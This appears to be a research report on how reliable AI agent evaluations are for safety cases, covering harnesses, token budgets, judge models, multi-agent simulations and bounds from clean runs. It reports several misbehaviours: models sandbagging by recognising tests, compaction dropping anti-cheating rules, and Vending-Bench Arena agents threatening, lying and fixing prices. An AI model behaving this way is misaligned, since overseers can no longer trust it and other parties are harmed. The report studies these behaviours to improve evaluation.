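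Across many benchmarks, the choice of model matters more than the choice of harness. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimates that the range of model effects is 5.2 times the range of harness effects, although both ranges depend on which models and harnesses the researchers included. The harness can still change which model ranks first. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how well rankings of the same models agree across harnesses, with 1 as full agreement. The estimate is 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard but 0.15 for Online-Mind2Web, where the uncertainty interval runs from nearly 0 to 0.58.

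Harnesses also affect whether a model follows rules. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested how well four models complied with conduct rules for banks. Qwen3.8-flash-next was the most compliant of the four when the harness included a reviewer, with 93.6 percent of cases correct. It was the least compliant, at 82.1 percent, when it could reach the policy only by searching for it. The order of the models is uncertain because their confidence intervals overlap, but Qwen did significantly worse with the search harness than with the reviewer harness. A developer who argues that an agent will respect its rules therefore has to test it in the harness that customers will use.

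### Summaries in long runs

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a run approaches the limit, many harnesses have the model write a summary to replace the earlier part of the record, so that the run can continue. This is called context compaction. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on the company's simulated cyberattacks when the harness used compaction. A test without it would have understated what the model could do.

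Summaries also lose information. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) selected 200 tasks that agents had solved in all three screening runs. After compaction, average accuracy on these tasks was 56.7 percent, and the best model reached 68.5 percent. The selection may explain some of that fall. An agent that solves a task 80 percent of the time has about an even chance of passing all three screening runs, and would later fail some attempts even without compaction.

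Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested models on longer projects, such as reproducing a research paper or rebuilding a program. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each scored about the same whether the harness compacted early and often or late and rarely, but the older GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the research papers fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 with early compaction. The researchers used only three research papers and two runs per setting, so they could have missed smaller effects.

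The summaries produced by compaction did drop rules. The program-rebuilding tasks came with three rules against cheating, including a ban on internet access. On average, about one of the three was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. The agents could recover much of their technical progress by rereading files on disk, but the rules existed only in the conversation. A good score after compaction is therefore no evidence that the agent still has its safety instructions, and a short test that never triggers compaction can't reveal the problem.

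### How much the agent may spend

Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens an agent can use, to keep tests affordable and comparable. AISI measured the effect of this cap on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to OpenAI, which cites AISI's results, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed the whole attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded no complete attacks and could not have known whether the models lacked the ability or had run out of tokens.

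McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, give results for five models on this range. Three were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability. The newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had levelled off after completing most of the steps. The researchers count a model as still improving if a tenfold increase in budget would add at least one percentage point, so the three may include models that were improving only slowly.

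The same team compared typical evaluation budgets with larger ones on five other benchmarks. The gains below are averages over six models.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
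| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gain on Terminal-Bench partly reflects a small increase in budget, and all six models were still improving there at 10 million tokens. Scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, barely changed with a budget more than 600 times the usual one. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. Hacking exercises allow such checks, so low budgets are especially risky in this area, where developers often rely on inability arguments.

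On AISI's shorter hacking exercises, success rises by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubles. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8 percent of the tasks only with a budget of 50 million tokens rather than 10 million. A run with the higher limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, but a full evaluation needs many tasks and several runs of each. Cheaper tests can answer some questions. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues could distinguish successive generations of models from 20 runs that stopped at 1 million tokens. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve, and safety cases often depend on those tasks.

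A low token cap can be a reasonable choice for tracking progress. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses 2.5 million tokens per task so that old and new models face the same conditions, and acknowledges that this understates what the best models can do. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI couldn't estimate the length of task at which they start to fail. But newer models gain more from a large budget than older ones, so a cap that once had little effect on the result can later understate ability by a lot. AISI estimates that with 2.5 million tokens, the best models succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take an expert roughly 2 hours, and that with 50 million tokens this rises to roughly 14 hours.

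Evaluators also have to decide how to divide a budget. Ten short runs give the agent ten fresh starts, whereas one long run gives it time to find and correct its mistakes. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two on Terminal-Bench, using the same total number of tokens. The average success rate was 65.7 percent for one long run and 72.0 percent for ten short runs, where one success in the ten was enough. Claude Opus 4.6, however, did better with the long run. An attacker could choose either approach, so evaluators should test both before making an inability argument.

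### What a low score can support

A success in a fair test shows that the model can do the task, but a failure shows only that it didn't do so with the tools, memory and budget it had, so the measured score is a lower bound on what the model could do in a better setup. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that evaluations can't establish upper bounds on capability, however thorough they are, because nobody has a principled way to tell when elicitation is complete. Its main example is a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of a set of software vulnerabilities. With another team's new harness, the same model exploited 71 percent on a single attempt and all of them with several attempts.

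Barnett and Thiergart allow a partial exception for misuse. There the evaluators need only be better than the attackers at drawing out dangerous capabilities, and don't have to find everything the model could ever do. They may have advantages over attackers, such as a version of the model without safety training or the ability to train it further for the task. These advantages disappear if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) or someone steals them. Barnett and Thiergart think the evaluations of 2024 fell short of the standard even where it was achievable in principle.

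A safety case can build on this exception by specifying the attacker and leaving a margin. Suppose a model solves 10 percent of a set of hacking exercises with 10 million tokens per attempt and 16 percent with 100 million, and the developer will add safeguards when the success rate reaches 40 percent. If the rate keeps rising by 6 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, it will reach 40 percent at a trillion tokens per attempt. One such attempt would cost $200,000 at 20 cents per million tokens, the rate for AISI's average run if it had used its full budget. The non-expert attacker in the safety case template by Goemans and colleagues has $1,000, enough for 5 billion tokens and a predicted success rate of about 26 percent. The margin looks adequate for that attacker but not for a government, which could afford the $200,000 attempt.

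This calculation depends on several assumptions. Tokens may become cheaper, and the attacker could divide the money among many attempts. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) finds that beyond a certain length, separate sessions improve results more than continuing a single one. The harness is the largest uncertainty, since a jump like GPT-4 Turbo's would use up the whole margin. A developer could reduce this uncertainty by having several teams build harnesses independently and reporting how far the best score exceeds the others. If the scores are close together and all far below the threshold, a much better harness is less likely, though still possible. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can also retest it when better harnesses appear and restrict access if necessary.

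OpenAI recommends that evaluators use the strongest setup a capable user could reasonably build, and describe the result as a lower bound if performance is still rising. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking when extra compute stops helping a model solve new tasks. A plateau in performance as compute increases is better evidence of inability than a single low score, but only for the harness tested.

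A safety margin over an attacker's budget and skill is a much weaker argument when the danger comes from the model acting on its own, because the developer has no attacker to measure the margin against. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a misaligned system might use its abilities better than any evaluator can get it to, and might also recognise the test and underperform on purpose.

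## Tests in which other AI models take part

An evaluator can restore a set of files to exactly the same state before every run, but an environment that contains another AI model, such as one that plays a customer, is much harder to reproduce. Both models' outputs are partly random, so each conversation has two sources of chance. The second model also responds to what the tested model writes, so two agents with the same task may get quite different replies from the customer. If the second model runs on a company's servers, the company may update or withdraw it, and then nobody can repeat the original test.

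### Simulated users

In the customer service benchmark τ-bench, the model playing the customer works from a written description of what the customer wants. According to *UserProxyBench* (2026), the successor τ²-bench also lets the simulated user act on the shared environment. The simulated user's mistakes can then change the environment as well as the conversation.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared simulated customers with real people in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They recruited 451 participants to play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, with three conversations per task, and had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2. It succeeded in 63.6 percent of its conversations with people and in up to 77.8 percent with simulated users. Chance probably inflates the second figure a little because it is the highest of many,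 but the agent also succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people.

The simulated users made the agent's job easier. They tended to provide all the details at once and seldom complained when the agent made a mistake. One percent of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29 percent of people's messages. On 50 of the tasks, the researchers instructed GPT-5-mini to behave more like the participants. Some habits improved, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index.

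A safety case might claim that an agent will follow its rules even when customers are vague or angry. Testing with a polite, well-organised simulated customer makes the agent look more dependable than it is, and extra runs with the same simulated customer won't correct the error. The participants were also playing a role, so real customers could behave differently from both.

The result also depends on which model plays the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench and found that its measured performance changed with the model simulating the user. Simulated users also make mistakes. In *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026), a judge model rated 28 percent of the messages it checked from an ordinary simulated user in airline tasks as missing the intent of the task. *UserProxyBench* scores simulated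 users separately from agents, by how well they follow their instructions. The most common failure it found hardly showed up in the agent's score, so an evaluator who looks only at that score could easily miss it.

Evaluators can keep the simulated user fixed by choosing a model with downloadable weights, since no provider can withdraw a saved copy. Nakash and colleagues used one such model, GPT-OSS-120B, in most of their tests. A fixed simulated user can still be unrealistic. Zhou and colleagues suggest running most comparisons with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the main conclusions hold.

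### Auditing models

Unlike a simulated customer, which has a fixed goal, an auditing model tries to bring out bad behaviour. Anthropic has released two open-source tools for this, Petri and Bloom. With Petri, a researcher describes a situation in a few sentences, such as an agent discovering fraud at the company it works for. An auditing model then plays the user, makes up the results of the agent's tool calls, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. A judge model scores the transcript. Bloom starts from a description of one behaviour, such as flattering users by agreeing with their false beliefs. It generates many scenarios meant to bring out the behaviour and measures how often they do. The researcher's written starting point is called a "seed" in both tools, but it doesn't fix any random choices, so two Bloom runs from the same seed can contain different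 scenarios.

Because the auditor adapts to each reply, two models tested from the same starting point may have very different conversations. This makes the test more realistic, since real attackers also adapt, but it makes scores harder to compare. One model may look worse only because the auditor happened to find a better line of attack. A reviewer can use a saved transcript to check what the model did and whether the judge scored it fairly, but a new audit may never reach the same situation.

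Nakash and colleagues compared a directed search for failures with repeated complete conversations on τ-bench. Their method saves the full state of a conversation before each user message. A model then picks a point where a different user message might change what the agent does, and writes three alternatives. The method starts a new branch from that point, using the alternative least similar to the original message. On the airline tasks, six complete conversations per task exposed at least one failure in 40 tasks and used about 1.1 million tokens. Two complete conversations plus four branches per task exposed failures in 43 tasks and used about 1.0 million. Increasing the number of complete conversations from four to six had not exposed failures in any additional tasks. The difference between 40 and 43 is small, but adding branches also exposed failures in more tasks in the other two domains.

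A search like this doesn't estimate how often customers would run into a failure, because it uses the moments and replies most likely to change the agent's behaviour. One transcript is enough to refute a claim that a model never does something. An audit that finds no failure, like a low score on a capability test, is weaker evidence, because a better auditor might have found one.

### Judge models

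When no program can check the result, evaluators often use a judge model. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the judge's noise from noise in the rest of the test. In each of its 258 scenarios, an agent must act on images sent by a simulated user, for example by reading a poster and adding the event to a calendar. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges each attempt on five criteria, and the agent must pass all five.

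The researchers ran the judge three times on the same saved transcripts to isolate its noise. The standard deviation of the success rate was 0.95 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.79 for Kimi 2.6. They also repeated the whole test three times with a fresh agent, user and environment, and the standard deviation was 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi. If each full repeat also included a fresh judgement, the full test should vary at least as much as the judge alone. Kimi's results varied less, which shows how rough these estimates are. With only three repeats, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half the estimate to six times the estimate.

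Replacing the judge had a much bigger effect than rerunning it. The table gives the success rates, in percent, that three judges assigned to some of the agents.

| Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | Gemini 3.0 Flash as judge | Qwen 3.5-397B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48.8 | 53.5 | 58.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.5 | 46.4 | 47.2 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 41.5 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| Qwen 3.5-27B | 34.9 | 39.5 | 47.3 |
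| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.7 | 36.8 | 36.8 |

Qwen 3.5-27B scored 12 points higher when the judge was Qwen than when it was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Qwen judge seems to favour models from its own family. Compared with the Gemini judge, it scored Qwen agents 6.8 points higher on average and other agents 1.3 points higher. All three judges ranked the agents in nearly the same order, so, as with the repairs to Terminal-Bench, the shift in scores matters mainly when they are compared with a fixed threshold.

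Three experts also labelled 100 of the attempts. They passed 44 by majority vote, while the Sonnet judge passed 34. Ma and colleagues prefer this judge because it wrongly passed only 2 of the 56 attempts that the experts failed. However, it also failed 12 of the 44 that the experts passed. Such strictness is dangerous in an inability argument because the judge's score understates what the model can do.

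A judge can be more reliable on one question than on another. The same benchmark uses a second judge to check whether the simulated user behaved sensibly. This judge flagged between 30 and 72 of the 258 scenarios, depending on the agent, and leaving those out barely changed the ranking. But in the sample of 100, it caught only 4 of the 10 simulated users that a human annotator considered failures, and it wrongly flagged 17 of the other 90. In the τ-bench study by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5.1 rated the agent as far more human-like than the participants did, but rated its success at the task slightly lower. An evaluator therefore has to check a judge against people on the question it will answer.

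### When agents respond to one another

Simulated users and auditors test one agent, whereas open-ended simulations test a group. In a group, a small difference in one agent's behaviour can spread because the other agents see its actions.

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, tested whether interaction increases or reduces the effects of small changes in a setup. They used models from four families: GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek. They ran each condition 30 times and treated the whole run as the unit of analysis.

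Their first simulation was a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated for ten rounds. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The researchers told each model to act as a strategic player and maximise its long-term payoff. They wrote this instruction as ordinary prose, as a bulleted list or as a table. When GPT-5.2 played against a copy of itself, it cooperated 98.2 percent of the time with the prose version and 23.0 percent with the bulleted version.

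To see what interaction contributed, they also had each model play against four simple programs: one that always cooperates, one that always defects, one that chooses at random, and one that copies its opponent's last move. The table shows how many percentage points the cooperation rate moved, in either direction, when the format changed. The figures for programs are averages over the four.

| Model | Prose to bullets, against programs | Prose to bullets, against a copy | Prose to table, against programs | Prose to table, against a copy |
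|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 58.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | 42.9 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | 7.4 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

With bullets, playing against a copy amplified the effect of the format change for three model families and damped it for DeepSeek. With a table instead of prose, playing against a copy damped the effect for GPT-5.2 and Claude, amplified it for Gemini, and made no detectable difference for DeepSeek. Whether interaction amplifies or damps the effect therefore depends on both the model and the format change, and can't be determined from tests of a single agent. Some of the amplification may also come from the test design, because both copies received the new format, whereas the programs stayed the same.

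The researchers also varied how they described the game and how they presented the history of earlier rounds. These changes usually had smaller effects. For GPT-5.2, the largest effects were 19.3 points from changing the description and 6.2 points from changing how they presented the history.

The second simulation put 100 agents on a social network for 15 rounds. Each had a fixed opinion on AI regulation and could post, repost, reply or stay silent. When the researchers described the agents in prose instead of bullets, GPT-5.2 agents still chose the same type of action 99.7 percent of the time. But the share of their replies and reposts aimed at agents with other opinions rose by 5.2 percentage points, and the network became less divided by opinion. Among DeepSeek agents, that share fell by 7.4 points. Some effects were more consistent across models. For example, making agents active more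 often increased the division in all four model families.

More runs can't show whether such a network resembles a real one. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, reviewed 21 simulation studies and found that fewer than half checked whether the agents varied as much as people do. Most of those that checked found less variety, and Wu and colleagues call the typical agent an "average persona". The absence of harm in a simulated population is therefore weak evidence for a safety argument about harms that start with a few unusual people.

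### How many simulated worlds stand behind a claim

Andon Labs's Vending-Bench is one of the best-known open-ended tests of frontier models. In the single-agent version, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. The headline score is an average over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. Andon Labs ran the Arena as outside testing of Claude Mythos Preview. The prompt included a threat to shut down agents that performed poorly, according to *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on that model's system card.

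In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) analysed 20 Arena runs with 13 models. They counted an email as misaligned if it contained a threat, manipulation, an attempt to fix prices or a false factual claim. A judge model classified the emails, and a program checked factual claims against the simulator's records. Of the 2,583 emails, 12.6 percent were misaligned, and every run contained some. Two judge models from other companies classified 11.5 and 10.4 percent as misaligned.

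Most multi-agent tests have few runs because each run takes so long. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) studies whether pricing agents collude to keep prices high, and a full run takes about 48 to 72 hours. *EconEvals* (2025) tests the same kind of behaviour in shorter runs with two sellers.

| Test | One full run | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, Ye and colleagues | 2 players, 10 rounds | 30 per condition |
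| Social network, Ye and colleagues | 100 agents, 15 rounds | 30 per condition |
| Price setting, *EconEvals* | 2 agents, 300 periods | 21 |
| Price setting, *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* | 1,000 periods | 10 per condition |
| Vending-Bench Arena, Li and colleagues | usually 4 agents, one simulated year | 20 in total, usually 4 per line-up |

Reports on Vending-Bench sometimes confuse its single-agent test with Arena, the version in which models compete. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. The article says Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. According to TechFeed, that figure is Opus 5's average over five runs of the single-agent test. In the Arena round, GPT-5.6 Sol came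 first with about $7,400 and Opus 5 second with about $7,000. Because a line-up usually gets only about four runs, even the correct figures are weak evidence about which model would win again.

### Why one simulated world is one observation

Suppose an evaluator simulates a town of 1,000 agents. A rumour spreads early on, and 900 of them rush to withdraw their money from the bank. The figure of 90 percent is precise for that town, but in a second town the rumour might die out and nobody would withdraw anything. The evaluator can only learn how often the rumour spreads by simulating more towns. Adding more agents to the first town or running it for longer would not help, because everything that happens there follows from the same early events.

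Arena emails are linked in a similar way. Li and colleagues found that an agent's odds of sending a misaligned email were 1.65 times as high if the recipient had recently sent it one. They don't claim that one email causes the next, but the association remains when they compare each agent with its own usual behaviour. They therefore resampled whole runs to calculate a 95 percent interval for the share of emails that were misaligned, which was 8.9 to 16.6 percent. If the emails had been independent, the interval would have been about a third as wide, from 11.3 to 13.9 percent. By this measure, the 2,583 emails carry about as much information as 280 independent ones.

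Even a count of 20 runs may overstate the evidence for some claims, because the study covers only around five combinations of models, with about four runs each. It gives better evidence about what those groups do than about what a new group would do. A developer also can't treat one model's behaviour in the Arena as a fixed property of that model, since different competitors might have provoked it more or less.

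The statistical analysis has to account for links between agents in the same simulation. *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a town of 25 agents in two groups and analysed hostile actions hour by hour. Its main model includes a separate term for each agent, because actions by the same agent tend to be alike. That term doesn't capture events that affect the whole town, such as an early quarrel that many agents hear about. To estimate how much such events vary, an analysis needs several towns per condition and has to treat each town as a unit.

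### What a few runs can show

A single run can establish that a failure is possible in a given setup. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion when it competed in the Arena against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In other business simulations at the company, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. One of those 9 runs would have been enough to refute a developer's claim that Fable 5 doesn't form cartels. How often it forms them is much less certain, since 9 out of 12 is compatible with a true rate from about 43 to 95 percent.

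The evaluator still has to check that the failure is what it appears to be. About 65 percent of the misaligned Arena emails contained false factual claims, which may be mistakes. Li and colleagues had summaries of the sender's reasoning for 218 misaligned emails, and only 33 of these showed a clear intention to mislead, collude or otherwise misbehave, mostly in cases of collusion. The summaries may leave out some intentions, so the true number could be higher. Even when false claims are not counted, 17 of the 20 runs contained misaligned emails. The evidence that these agents try to fix prices is therefore stronger than the evidence that they deliberately lie.

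A modest number of runs can also show what makes a failure more likely, if the evaluator changes one factor at a time and the effect is large. The 75-point fall in GPT-5.2's cooperation was easy to detect with 30 runs per condition. Showing that a failure is rare takes far more runs. If a model formed no cartel in four Arena runs, its true rate of forming cartels could still be as high as about 50 percent.

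## What a given number of runs can and cannot establish

One well-recorded run can prove that a behaviour is possible. Runs without the behaviour can only limit how often it could plausibly occur, and no number of them can rule it out. For example, an agent that deletes the wrong files once in a million runs would almost certainly pass a test of a thousand runs. How tight the limit is depends on the number of runs and how independent they are of one another.

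### The bound from a clean record

Suppose an agent fails in a fraction *p* of its runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that *n* runs are all clean is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, an evaluator sets this chance to 5 percent and solves for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The result is a 95 percent upper bound: if the true rate were higher, a clean record would occur less than 5 percent of the time. The probability that the true rate is below the bound need not be 95 percent, because it also depends on what the evaluator had reason to believe before the test.

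| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in 1,000 uses, if the true rate equals the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 3% | almost 100% |
| 300 | 1% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 10% |

From about 30 runs upwards, the 95 percent confidence bound is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computer networks, uses the rule to plan its tests and needs a few hundred runs in each condition to claim that an agent does damage less than 1 percent of the time. The number of runs needed also depends on the confidence level. *CORE-RL* (2026) needs about 45 clean episodes for a bound of 5 percent at 90 percent confidence, and would need 59 at 95 percent.

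The usual formula for error bars doesn't work when no failures have been observed. It estimates the standard error as the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the observed failure rate and *n* is the number of runs, so with no failures it gives an error of zero however few the runs. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue more generally that such error bars are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred data points.

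A set of runs that includes one failure can still be evidence that failures are rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* compares two hypotheses, that a model responds harmfully to 1 percent of prompts or to 0.5 percent. After 520 clean responses, the odds of the higher rate fall to about a fourteenth of their earlier value. One harmful response in 520 would still cut the odds to about a seventh, because a model with the higher rate should have produced about five. If the rates are instead 0.1 and 0.05 percent, 520 clean responses reduce the odds of the higher rate by only 23 percent, and one harmful response in 520 raises them by about half.

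### Many uses and many attempts

The last column of the table comes from the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, the chance of at least one failure in *N* independent uses. An agent that fails once in 10,000 uses has about a 10 percent chance of failing at least once in 1,000 uses and a 63 percent chance in 10,000. In 100,000 uses, a failure is almost certain. To put an upper bound of 10 percent on the chance of any failure in 1,000 uses, a developer therefore needs nearly 30,000 clean runs. At $10 each, the average cost of AISI's longer hacking runs, those runs would cost about $300,000. The same assurance for a million uses would cost about $300 million.

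For misuse, *N* is the number of attempts an attacker can make, and the result also depends on whether a failed attempt erases earlier progress. Evaluators often divide a dangerous task into milestones and test the agent from a prepared starting point at each one. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) work out what a clean record at every milestone implies about a long series of attempts, each a single try at one milestone.

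Suppose a task has four milestones, and the agent has a 1 percent chance of passing each one on each attempt. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it has about a one in a million chance of finishing within 100 attempts. If it keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in 100 attempts, and the chance rises to 1.8 percent.

The same clean record therefore supports very different claims, depending on how much progress a failure erases. From ten clean tests at each of four milestones, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues can conclude with 97.5 percent confidence that the chance of finishing within 169 attempts is at most 1 percent, if every failure erases all progress. If failures erase nothing, they can conclude this for only 10 attempts. An agent that can save files, or an attacker who keeps notes, is closer to the second case. Both figures also assume that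 the agent's chance of passing a milestone is never higher in use than in the test, whatever it has learned from earlier failures. The milestone tests don't check this assumption.

### Noise between runs and uncertainty about tasks

When an agent succeeds on some tasks and fails on others, its average score is uncertain for two reasons. Another run of the same tasks might go differently, and another set of tasks might be easier or harder. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two by treating the tasks as a random sample from a large population of similar ones. With *n* tasks and *K* runs of each, the variance of the average score is

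(*V*ₜ + *V*ᵣ/*K*) / *n*,

where *V*ₜ is the variance in the true success rate from task to task, and *V*ᵣ is the average variance between runs of the same task. More runs shrink only the second term.

DeepSWE-preview, one of the coding agents in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, solved 34.4 percent of 500 tasks. With one run per task, the total standard error is the square root of 0.344 × 0.656 / 500, or about 2.1 percentage points. Variation between runs contributes 1.5 points, measured as the standard deviation between repeats of the whole benchmark. Because variances add, the choice of tasks contributes the square root of 2.1² − 1.5², also about 1.5 points.

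| Runs per task | Error from runs (points) | Error from tasks (points) | Total standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Suppose a developer must add safeguards unless the agent's success rate on tasks of this kind is below 38 percent. With one run per task, the upper end of the 95 percent interval is 38.6 percent, so the evidence doesn't show that the rate is below the threshold. With ten runs per task, the upper end falls to 37.5 percent, which is low enough. If the threshold were 37 percent, no number of repeats would be enough, and the developer would need more tasks.

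The error from sampling tasks disappears if the claim concerns only these 500 tasks, but a safety case is nearly always about tasks outside the test. An evaluator who treats all 5,000 attempts from ten repeats as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.7 points, less than half the correct figure for the wider claim. Even the correct figure understates the uncertainty if the benchmark's makers chose the tasks for convenience rather than at random.

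Spreading a fixed number of runs over more tasks usually gives a more precise average score. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, compare two ways of using 400 runs when results vary five times as much between tasks as between runs of the same task. Testing 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68 percent lower than testing 10 tasks 40 times each. But an evaluator who needs to know how often an agent misbehaves in one particular scenario has to repeat that scenario.

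Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce noise between runs, even when it succeeds. In an example from Miller, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature 0, it gets each question either always right or always wrong. This removes the noise between runs but triples the variance between questions, and the evaluator can't reduce the remaining error by repeating questions.

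### Comparing two agents

A safety case may also need to compare two agents, for example to show that a new version is no more capable than the old one, or that a safeguard works. The number of repeats depends on the size of the difference that the evaluator wants to detect. Suppose the evaluator accepts a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. If each full repeat of the benchmark has a standard deviation of σ points and the true difference is δ points, each agent needs about

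2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ² ≈ 15.7 σ²/δ²

repeats. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent and the 0.84 from the 80 percent. The table gives the results in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* for the smallest, median and largest standard deviations in that study.

| True difference (points) | Repeats per agent, σ = 0.7 | Repeats per agent, σ = 1.5 | Repeats per agent, σ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 36 | 51 |
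| 2 | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

At the median, detecting a difference of 2 points takes 9 repeats of the 500 tasks for each agent, or 9,000 runs in total. Detecting a difference of 1 point takes four times as many runs. With three repeats for each agent, an evaluator could reliably detect only differences of about 3.4 points or more. Failing to find a difference in such a small test is therefore weak evidence that a new version is no more dangerous than the old one.

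These numbers account only for noise between runs, so they show which agent is better on the 500 tasks. For conclusions about similar tasks, Miller recommends giving both agents the same tasks and analysing the difference in score on each one. This removes much of the variation caused by task difficulty, because a hard task tends to lower both scores. If the two sets of scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference is half what it would be with separate sets of tasks.

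When failures are rare, comparing two models takes many more prompts than bounding one model's failure rate. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, it takes about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Bounding one model's rate at 1 percent takes only 299 clean responses.

### Intraclass correlation and overdispersion

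In terms of the variances *V*ₜ (between tasks) and *V*ᵣ (between runs), the intraclass correlation introduced earlier is

*V*ₜ / (*V*ₜ + *V*ᵣ).

It is about 0.5 for DeepSWE-preview in the example above. Mustahsan and colleagues estimated it from 64 runs per question on GAIA, which has three levels of difficulty, and on 50 questions from FRAMES, a test of finding and combining information from several documents. Both models in the table could search the web.

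| Test | GPT-4o, score | GPT-4o, correlation | GPT-5, score | GPT-5, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 1 | 22.7% | 0.561 | 62.3% | 0.774 |
| GAIA level 2 | 23.2% | 0.662 | 54.2% | 0.745 |
| GAIA level 3 | 6.6% | 0.304 | 44.2% | 0.629 |
| FRAMES | 63.5% | 0.735 | 77.3% | 0.496 |

GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4o on both GAIA and FRAMES, but its correlation was higher on GAIA and lower on FRAMES. By this measure, a higher-scoring agent is not always more consistent.

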